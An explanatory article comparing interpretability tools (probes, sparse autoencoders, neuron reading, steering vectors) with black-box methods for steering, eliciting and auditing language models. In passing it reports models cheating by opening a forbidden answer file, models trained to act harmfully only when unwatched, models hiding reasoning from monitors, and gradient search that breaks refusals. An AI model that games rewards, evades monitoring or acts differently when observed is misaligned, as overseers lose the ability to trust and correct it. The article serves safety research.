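# Using interpretability to steer models, elicit capabilities and find adversarial inputs, compared with black-box methods

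## White-box access, interpretability and black-box methods

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Most users see only its input and output, and black-box methods work with these alone. Anyone who holds the model's files can also read and change its weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output as it runs) and its gradients (which indicate what small change would move the output most). Researchers call this white-box access, whether or not anyone understands what the numbers mean.

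*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to learn what models have learned and why they behave as they do. The survey's central question is whether this understanding makes models safer. Experiments can settle the narrower question of whether looking inside a model works better than careful prompting, repeated sampling or some extra training for changing what the model does or finding out what it can do.

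### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta that many interpretability researchers use, has 32 layers, and each of its embeddings has 4,096 entries.

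Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the position of a verb can receive something from the subject several words earlier. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write as

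$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)}, \qquad \mathbf{r}^{(0)} = \mathbf{e}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ is the embedding, and $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP at layer $i$. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next.

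Activations are all the numbers that a network computes while processing an input, including the residual stream. They vary with the input, while the weights stay the same. In this literature, a neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. It computes one number, and the MLP multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore study both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream.

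A gradient measures how much a result would change if a number rose slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but the same calculation works for activations and the input. Arora and colleagues used it to find the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should give "are" a higher logit than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent", so they used the difference between the two logits as the result to explain. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two phrases by the gradient of that difference to estimate roughly how much the neuron contributed. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and froze every other neuron at its average value. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior on this task almost perfectly.

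The last idea to have in hand is that a direction can stand for a concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher feeds the network many texts about cats, averages the activations and gets, say, [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The arrow from the origin to that point is the "cat" direction, and the further a new activation reaches along the arrow, the more cat there is in the input. (With a real model one would also subtract the average over similar texts without cats, since otherwise the arrow picks up whatever all the texts share.)

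Under the linear representation hypothesis, models generally store concepts this way. Under a companion hypothesis, superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can do this by storing features as almost perpendicular vectors, for which a high-dimensional space has plenty of room. Both remain hypotheses. Straight directions have worked well in practice, but some researchers now also look for curved shapes in activation space, a shift that the blog post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1* calls a "geometric turn".

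### Four ways to read activations

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations to detect a property. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers first used probes to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic category or sentence length. Current uses are more practical. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, which gave models maths puzzles together with a file of the answers and an instruction not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded success, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe that detected cheating to penalise them during training. A probe that scores well shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher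 has to change the activations and observe the output.

The logit lens decodes a middle layer as if it were the last. A model normally applies its final matrix, which converts activations into token scores, only after the last layer. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a researcher can apply that matrix earlier, such as after layer 16 of 32, and get a ranked list of tokens that is roughly what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If "Texas" tops the list in the middle layers and "Austin" only near the end, that is some evidence that the model computes the state first. The method can also return gibberish when the information is present, because a middle layer may not store it in a form that the final matrix can decode. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each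 layer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{f} = g\big(W(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{c}\big)$$

Training sets the matrix $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The result $\mathbf{f}$ has many more entries than $\mathbf{x}$, and the function $g$ sets most of them to zero. A decoder reconstructs $\mathbf{x}$ from the remaining entries, and training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features. People, or other models, then read the texts on which each feature fires and write a description. An early success was a feature for "God" in a toy model with 512 neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten, closer inspection showed that such a feature might fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with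 no connection to God at all, and different teams found different features in the same model. Arora and colleagues point out that the reconstruction also leaves an error term that nobody can interpret.

Researchers can read single neurons without a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds the token "John" to the output for both a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes this neuron fire does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see two unrelated topics, even though the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases.

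For years most researchers thought individual neurons couldn't be interpreted, because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence, and estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

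Later measurements support the view that neurons are readable, with some caveats. In 2023, Cammarata's own project interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but that was an older model and a different measure, so the blogger thezvi is right in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable. Within GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times reports, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

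In a companion paper from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether short descriptions predict when a neuron in a newer Qwen model fires. The descriptions did so with 95% accuracy against random text, which is an easy contrast. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. These results don't remove Nanda's other worry, which the Hindustan Times also reports, that one may make sense of some of what a neuron does and still have no guarantee of a complete picture.

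### Four kinds of method

Besides reading a model's internals, people also try to change the model or elicit behavior from it. Their methods come in four kinds.

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. Examples include rewriting the prompt and sampling a hundred answers to a hard problem, then keeping the best.

Behavioural fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour, such as a few thousand well-judged refusals written by people. The training program needs access to the weights to change them, but the people involved supply and inspect only behaviour. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service to customers who never see the weights. The behavioural baseline is the best result that prompting, sampling or this sort of fine-tuning can reach, and more sophisticated methods have to beat it.

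Uninterpreted optimisation works directly on gradients or activations without anyone needing to understand them. A clear example is a gradient-guided search for inputs that break a model's refusals. A program uses gradients to estimate which token change would make a forbidden answer more likely, tries it, and repeats. The resulting text is often nonsense to a human reader, and the person running the program may not know why it works.

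Interpretability-based methods rely on a human or automated understanding of what some part of the model represents or does. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picks out neurons by what makes them fire and what they output. The experimenters then add the chosen neurons' output vectors to the activations as steering vectors while the model runs.

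People often confuse uninterpreted optimisation with interpretability because both need white-box access, share software and vocabulary, and frequently end in the same operation. For example, a vector found by an optimiser and one chosen after reading a neuron's description are both called steering vectors and are added to the residual stream in the same way. Probes can also fall into either category. An engineer who trains a probe on labelled activations and uses it as an alarm has built a classifier without learning anything about how the model computes. If a researcher uses the same probe to find which layer determines an answer, and then changes that layer, the intervention relies partly on an understanding of the model.

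One test of whether a method relies on interpretability, and not only on white-box access, is whether it would still work if the descriptions and labels of the model's parts were scrambled. Gradient search would still work, but choosing neurons by their descriptions would not. Some studies use both kinds of method. The verb-agreement experiment by Arora and colleagues ranks neurons by a formula, so scrambling would not affect it. They also studied questions that lead from a city to its state to the state's capital, found small sets of neurons that encode the step from city to state, and changed the model's output by steering those neurons. This second result depends on knowing what the neurons represent.

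Successes from white-box access and successes from interpretability support different conclusions. If gradient search finds a failure that months of chatting with the model missed, that is a good argument for giving auditors the weights, but not for training sparse autoencoders, because the search didn't involve interpreting any features. Conversely, interpretability can succeed without showing that white-box access was necessary. Shone and Dunlap report that steering a model with neurons chosen by descriptions of what they do works about as well as trained methods, so the descriptions replaced a set of training examples. This is a real gain for interpretability, but a sentence in the prompt might have worked as well.

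Their detection results were different. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When the better classifier is a probe, it needs access to the model's activations but not an understanding of what they represent. People who call both access and understanding "interpretability" will count this as a success for interpretability. Arora and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, also note that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries.

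### Five jobs and their behavioural rivals

White-box methods compete with behavioural ones on five jobs, and each has a natural rival that needs no look inside.

- Steering means changing a model's behaviour while it runs, and its rival is a well-written instruction in the prompt, or fine-tuning where the change should be permanent.
- Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability or state a fact that it has but does not show by default, which one can also attempt by asking in many different ways, by prefilling (writing the opening of the answer and letting the model continue) or by fine-tuning on a few good answers.
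- Adversarial input search looks for inputs that make a model fail, a job that human testers and other language models already do by writing prompts and reading the replies.
- Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has a chosen body of knowledge, and the plain alternative is to fine-tune it to decline questions on the subject.
- Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while somebody perturbs its activations to make it misbehave, in competition with ordinary adversarial training, where the attacks are written prompts.

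## How to test whether looking inside a model adds anything

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has proposed a rule of thumb for predicting whether interpretability or black-box methods will do better on a given problem. It starts by distinguishing properties that are visible in a model's inputs and outputs, such as whether it follows instructions or flatters its users, from those that are visible only indirectly or not at all. For instance, when a model defends a claim, the answer alone may not show whether the model treats the claim as true or is arguing backwards from a conclusion.

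Standard machine learning is very good at fixing problems that are visible in a model's behaviour. A developer collects inputs like those the model will receive and a way to judge the outputs, such as correct labels, expert demonstrations, or grades from a person or a program. Training then adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, and nobody has to know how the network produces them. Marks therefore concludes that interpretability-based methods are unlikely to beat the best ordinary training when a fault is easy to elicit and easy to detect.

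Researchers can, for example, compute a steering vector against flattery from pairs of answers, one flattering and one frank. But those pairs are already a training set, so researchers can also fine-tune a model on them directly. Marks expects much the same of most interpretability work on accurate classifiers and on resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, tests this prediction directly.

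### Where the standard recipe breaks down

The recipe needs sound judgements and suitable data, and Marks describes a structural obstruction to each.

Overseers misjudge work they don't understand. For example, a coding model might cheat on its tests so subtly that reviewers miss it, even with AI help. They would then give the code a good grade, and training on that grade would reward the cheating. The model's activations might still contain the information that the code cheats, even if the model denies it when asked. Reviewers could correct the grade if they had a method for reading this information. Marks notes that the reviewers' ignorance explains only why ordinary training works poorly here. Interpretability can help only if the information is also in the model and asking for it fails.

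Data can't distinguish a good model from a bad one when nobody can collect the cases on which they would differ. Suppose every chest X-ray with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another. A classifier can score perfectly by recognising the hospital, and more training on the same images won't correct this. Getting the missing images might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. Someone who could see which cues the classifier relies on could remove its reliance on the hospital without new images.

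Marks adds that when data or judgement falls short, the usual response is to try harder to improve it. This is often simpler than using interpretability, and he thinks that outside research, people should probably try it first. In the X-ray case, a modest set of images from a third hospital that treats both sick and healthy patients might be enough.

How often developers run into the first obstruction depends on how much they can learn from a model's outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that developers will learn less from these as models improve. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained why the team changed course in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that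 could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

One reason to want white-box monitors is that models now do more of their problem-solving without showing it in their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is forensic: Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what drove this behavior. These are a company team's reasons for its own priorities. They make a good case for wanting white-box monitors, but they don't show that the monitors work.

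### The elicitation confounder

It is hard to tell whether a white-box tool helps when the auditor can also question the model. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model favours one make of car. She inspects some SAE features, asks the model forty questions and correctly reports the bias. People will probably credit the features, although the questions alone might have been enough. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this error the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They point out that earlier auditing benchmarks neither limited the number of questions nor controlled what a model would say about itself, so auditors could often get the hidden information by asking. They see a similar difficulty in work on secret-keeping models.

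To solve this, they built models whose honesty about themselves they could set in advance. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and gave each a hidden rule for answering yes or no. Each input uses ten fields to describe a car to buy, a film to watch or a possible policy violation. Five fields take one of two values (black or white, leather or cloth) and five are numbers. The rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. In one example, the model reports a policy violation when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, and the other seven fields make no difference.

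A third of the models learned only to give decisions. Another third also learned to state the true reason after each decision. The rest learned to state a false reason that names only fields the rule ignores. In all three groups the rule is stored in the weights, so a tool can't find it by reading the prompt.

An AI agent then saw ten random inputs with the model's answers and had to predict the answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 studied the ten examples and wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it. One version of the agent got only these examples. Another also got the text the model produced after the experimenters prefilled its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because". The remaining versions each got the examples and the output of one white-box tool on the same ten inputs.

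Two of the tools use gradients to score each input token by how strongly the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits responds to it, then add up the scores for each field. One of them, relevance patching (RelP), modifies the backward calculation that produces the gradient. Circuit tracing follows influence from one feature to another through the layers. The table gives the percentage of unseen answers that each agent predicted correctly, averaged over trees of all sizes. All the agents except the voting program in the last row used the same two language models and the same instructions.

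| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Questioning by prefill | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, with a vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

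The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points in each direction. When the models explained themselves truthfully, questioning scored highest, but RelP came close, so Zhong and colleagues say only that questioning matched or exceeded every white-box tool. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient methods scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the examples alone. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any column.

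False explanations did limited damage. The agent that relied on questioning named the decoy fields in 21.8% of cases, compared with 15.2% expected by chance, and was about two points less accurate than an agent that asked no questions.

The gradient methods gained most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, RelP beat examples alone by about 10 points when explanations were absent or false, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50. Such scarcity may be rare in practice, since anyone who can compute gradients has the model and can usually run it thousands of times. The ten inputs were also random. An auditor who could choose them would change one field at a time and see how the answer changed, which is close to what a gradient estimates. Zhong and colleagues name chosen queries as a natural next step, and a black-box agent that could choose its queries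 would be much harder to beat.

Scrambling the labels would also leave the gradient scores unchanged, since the scores are assigned to words in the input. The clearest white-box success in this benchmark is therefore evidence that access to the weights helps, while the SAE agent, which did read features, had no success.

### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues explain the split by distinguishing two things a tool might detect. Task representation is information about the input, such as the car being a BMW. Decision computation is how the model uses that information, in particular whether the brand affects its answer. The activations of a model that has just read about a BMW will contain plenty of brand information even if the model decides on price alone. In that case, a tool that reports "brand" describes the activations accurately but doesn't help predict the decision.

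They tested this on 80 of the car-buying models. Each tool gave every two-valued field an importance score, and they measured how much of the variation in those scores was explained by which field it was, and how much more by whether the rule used it. For the logit lens, which scored a field by how strongly its name appeared in the readout, the figures were 47% and 2%. For RelP they were 3% and 56%. The plain gradient showed a weaker version of RelP's pattern, with 5% and 19%.

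In a separate check on all ten fields, the researchers measured how often a field that belonged to the rule outscored one that didn't. The rate was above 79% for both gradient methods and about 50% for SAE features, which is no better than chance.

Gradients still gave only part of the rule. When the rule used four fields, every agent in the main comparison scored between 57% and 61%, although RelP was far better than the examples alone for identifying the right fields. A complete four-field tree has 15 branching points, each of which can have its own threshold, and ten examples are too few to determine those thresholds. An agent can learn from RelP that price matters, but not whether the cutoff is $30,000 or $50,000.

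The explanation is convincing for the logit lens, but there are other possible reasons why SAEs and circuit tracing failed. The SAE dictionaries predate the fine-tuned rules, so they may have had no feature for what the models later learned. The circuit traces were so large that they had to be filtered and cut to about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5.1 to read them. Some of the failure may therefore come from how the evidence was passed to the agent.

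Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single small model, a light form of fine-tuning and artificial rules over neatly labelled fields. They argue that failure in such a favourable setting is still a bad sign for harder audits. That argument is fair for audits meant to find which inputs drive a decision, but weaker for audits that look for a concept. A larger model may well have a feature for deception, while nobody would expect a ready-made feature for cars under a certain price with cloth seats.

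Newer tools may also do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool outperformed baselines on an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool also found cases where the model appeared to detect that it was being tested but didn't say so, which is the kind of unspoken information Marks has in mind. In a full audit, however, agents also learn by questioning the model, so the tool's measured advantage depends on how thoroughly the baseline agents questioned it.

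### How much new information a gain requires

The confounder can be put as a formula. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_1$ the accuracy of the best one that has $W$ as well. Zhong and colleagues prove that

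$$0 \le A_1 - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The term $I$ is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer, on average, for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the tool only repeats what questioning has already revealed, both $I$ and the possible gain are zero.

The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the right-hand inequality, suppose the predictor puts the chance of a "yes" at $\eta$. Its best guess is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. The tool's output changes $\eta$ to $\eta'$, so the average gain in accuracy is at most the average of $|\eta' - \eta|$. By Pinsker's inequality, each $|\eta' - \eta|$ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the old and new forecasts. The average of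 these square roots is at most the square root of the average, and the average KL divergence is the mutual information, which gives the bound.

To find the least information behind a given gain, square both sides and double. A gain of 5 percentage points requires

$$I \ge 2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries about 0.69 nats. The minimum the tool has to supply is therefore low, at less than 1% of the information in such an answer. This minimum is nearly exact in the simplest case. If the examples leave a predictor at 50:50 and the tool moves it to 55:45 in one direction or the other, accuracy rises by 5 points and the tool has supplied 0.00501 nats.

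Extra information doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 90% given the examples alone, and the tool's output moves it to 80% half the time and to 100% the other half. The tool then adds about 0.075 nats of information, fifteen times the earlier figure, but accuracy stays at 90% because "yes" is still the best guess in both cases.

The bound concerns the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 with ten examples falls short of that. The last row of the table shows by how much. A simple program sampled many decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote. It had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a tree, but it never looked inside the model. It still beat the unaided agent in every column and came within 0.2 points of RelP when explanations were false. A measured gain of 5 points therefore doesn't prove that a tool supplied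 0.005 nats of new information, because the tool may have helped the agent make better use of the information it already had. RelP did identify the right fields more reliably than the voting program did, so it probably supplied some new information as well.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Give both sides the same queries, and report results for several numbers of them. RelP's lead over the bare examples was more than twice as large with three examples as with ten, so a single budget can make a tool look either impressive or marginal.
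- Spend the same effort on tuning. Zhong and colleagues kept the instructions fixed in their main comparison, but they also had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours and $600 on 78 attempts to improve a white-box agent. It gained only 1 or 2 points over RelP. If it had gained 10, the obvious next question would have been what the same 25 hours could do for the prompts of a black-box agent.
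- Score the result on cases that played no part in choosing the method. Claude Code worked only on car-buying models that gave no explanations. Its final agent led RelP by 2.0 points on those, by 1.4 on other decisions and by 0.8 on models with false explanations.
- Measure the cost to the model's general abilities. The tools here only read activations, so the models stayed as they were. Steering and unlearning change the model, and a method can appear to remove a behaviour when it has really made the model worse at everything.
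- Build the strongest prompted baseline you can, then test the tool on top of it. Marks observes that in all the work he knows on classifying statements as true or false, asking the model with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline. The main comparison by Zhong and colleagues has a gap here too: the agents with white-box tools didn't receive the model's explanations. It therefore measures tools against questioning, while the formula concerns what a tool adds for an auditor who has already asked.

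## Building a steering vector and checking its side effects

Making a steering vector is quick, but finding out what else it changes takes much longer. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the technique, describes running the model on a pair of prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracting one prompt's activations at a chosen layer from the other's. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used hundreds of pairs instead of one, and their method is now standard. Making each vector took them under five minutes on one GPU.

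### From contrasting examples to a tested vector

The first step is to write pairs of examples that differ in the chosen behaviour and in as little else as possible. Panickssery and colleagues used two-option questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question appeared twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (here, accepting correction) and once with the other letter, so the two copies differed by a single token. Because the letter itself also affects the activations, the answer that shows the behaviour should be A about as often as B. Otherwise, the vector will partly represent "A rather than B". *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that results on Llama 3 levelled off at around 80 to 100 examples.

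Next, run the model on every example and record the residual stream. With multiple-choice pairs, the natural place to record is the answer letter. Free text has no such spot, so the method in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) averages the activations over all the tokens of a response. The steering vector is the difference between the two group means:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{a}(x_i^{-})$$

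Here $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the recorded activation, $x_i^{+}$ is an example that shows the behaviour, and $x_i^{-}$ is its partner. Whatever the two groups share, such as question topics, cancels out.

The next step is to choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 and found the largest effects at or near layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. For Llama 3, Hao and colleagues chose layer 15 in the 8B model and layer 29 in the 70B model, which are also somewhat before the middle. Later layers tend to work badly. When Panickssery and colleagues added their layer-13 vector at other layers of the 7B model, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the information by then.

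Researchers also have to choose the token positions at which to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues added it at every position after the user's prompt, while Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, added theirs to the prompt as well.

The strength needs a development set, meaning prompts that serve only for tuning. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, wanted to stop models from refusing harmless requests. They built vectors from 256 examples and tried five strengths between 0.5 and 4 on another 100. They kept the strength with the widest gap between the share of harmless requests that the model answered and the share of harmful ones. (A strength of 2 in one paper may be a strength of 10 in another, since vectors differ in length and researchers scale them differently.)

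The last step is to test the vector on prompts that played no part in any of these choices. Panickssery and colleagues instead picked their layer by its effect on the same 50 questions that they used to report results. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, chose one strength per method on their full evaluation set, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the results. By contrast, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixed the direction, layer, position and strength before scoring any test item.

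New questions are still an easy test of a steering vector if they have the same format as the examples used to build it. Hao and colleagues' vectors worked on held-out multiple-choice questions but made no obvious difference on 540 questions the team wrote to resemble what users might ask. Panickssery and colleagues' vectors did carry over to open-ended answers, but most of the open-ended prompts were held-out multiple-choice questions with the options removed, so the test stayed closer to the examples used to build the vectors.

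### Adding a direction and removing one

To steer, add the vector to an activation $\mathbf{h}$ at strength $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

To remove a direction, subtract the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it, an operation that mathematicians call projecting the direction out:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}}\,\mathbf{v}$$

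The dot product $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results.

Take a toy model whose activations have three numbers. Examples that show the behaviour average (2, 0, 1) and the others average (0, 0, 1), so

$$\mathbf{v} = (2,0,1) - (0,0,1) = (2,0,0)$$

The 1 in third place has cancelled because both groups had it. Now suppose that the model produces $\mathbf{h} = (1,1,0)$ on a new prompt. Steering at strength 0.5 gives

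$$(1,1,0) + 0.5\,(2,0,0) = (2,1,0)$$

To remove the direction from the original $\mathbf{h}$ instead, first compute $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 2$ and $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 4$. Then

$$(1,1,0) - \tfrac{2}{4}\,(2,0,0) = (0,1,0)$$

Steering at strength −0.5 would also have given (0, 1, 0), but only by coincidence. If $\mathbf{h}$ had been (3, 1, 0), steering at −0.5 would have given (2, 1, 0), while removal would still have given (0, 1, 0). Removal deletes however much of the direction is present, so it has no strength to tune. Unlike steering with a large negative strength, it also can't push the model past zero towards the opposite behaviour.

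Zero is not always a neutral value, though. Group means of (7, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 1) would give the same $\mathbf{v}$, but removing that direction would set the first number to 0, far from anything either group produced. Someone who removes a direction should check where ordinary text falls along it.

### Other sources of a direction

A probe's weights can also be used as a steering direction. This requires a training run as well as the same labelled examples, and the direction may not steer the behaviour well, because training puts the most weight on whatever separates the two groups most reliably. Suppose the groups' activations differ by 2 in the first number, which is very noisy, and by only 0.1 in the third, which is very steady. The probe may then put most of its weight on the third number, even if changing that number has no effect on the behaviour.

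Each feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a direction that the decoder uses to rebuild activations. This direction can serve as a steering vector without any contrasting examples. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but anybody can use one that has been released. The bigger risk is that the SAE may have no suitable feature. The blog post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites a case where SAEs trained on a chat model's activations over ordinary pretraining text missed the model's refusal direction.

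The output vector of a single neuron, which is one column of the MLP's last weight matrix, is smaller still. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead count how often each column's activation is higher in the good example of a pair than in the bad one, and keep the columns whose results are most consistent across pairs. They also apply this method to columns of attention matrices.

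Steering a single number out of 128 in one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat raised accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%. A method that steered the whole head reached 73.7%. Steering other numbers in the same head lowered accuracy, which suggests that a whole-head vector mixes useful changes with harmful ones. Finding a useful number requires a search, and the 74.5% may partly reflect luck because it was the best result among the roughly 32 single numbers that Feng and colleagues sampled in that head.

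All these methods need either a good set of examples or a ready-made part of the model. An auditor may have neither, for instance if a model misbehaves only on rare inputs that nobody has found. The blog post on single-example vectors addresses this case by using gradients to find a vector that makes a chosen response more or less likely on one prompt. It tests the method on a model from Poser, a test set that includes models trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implies that nobody is watching. The best vector came from one prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding it turned 93.4% of the model's benign choices harmful, and subtracting it turned 83.4% of its harmful choices benign. The Poser paper had tried a mean-difference vector built from well-behaved prompts, but both adding and subtracting it led to harmful choices, which suggests that it didn't capture the difference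 between benign and harmful behavior.

Single-example vectors vary a lot depending on the example used, and the 93.4% result is for whichever of several vectors did best on the test set. Success can also be hard to define. When Gemma 2 2B continues a false opening, such as a claim that Einstein is best known as a musician, it tends to write "Just kidding!" and correct itself. The optimised vectors removed "Just kidding!", but the model then switched to the true facts without warning, which a test that searched for the phrase would have counted as a complete success.

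A different refinement keeps a single direction but varies the strength by token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes every token equally. They therefore compute the strength from the activation itself:

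$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)\,\mathbf{z}$$

One option is to train $\mathbf{w}$, $b$ and the direction $\mathbf{z}$ so that the steered activations match those that the instruction produces. This needs a training run and, as a greater drawback, an instruction that already works. It also needs more data than a mean-difference vector. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a mean-difference vector kept a fairly large share of its effect when built from only a few examples, but the all-layer version of this method did not.

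### Incoherence and lost ability

Steering too strongly makes a model's text incoherent. In the multiple-choice tests by Hao and colleagues, the share of answers that showed the target behaviour rose until the strength reached about 2 in Llama 3 8B and about 6 in the 70B model, then fell. Beyond 10, the models wrote gibberish. If the target score drops as strength rises, the steering may therefore be too strong.

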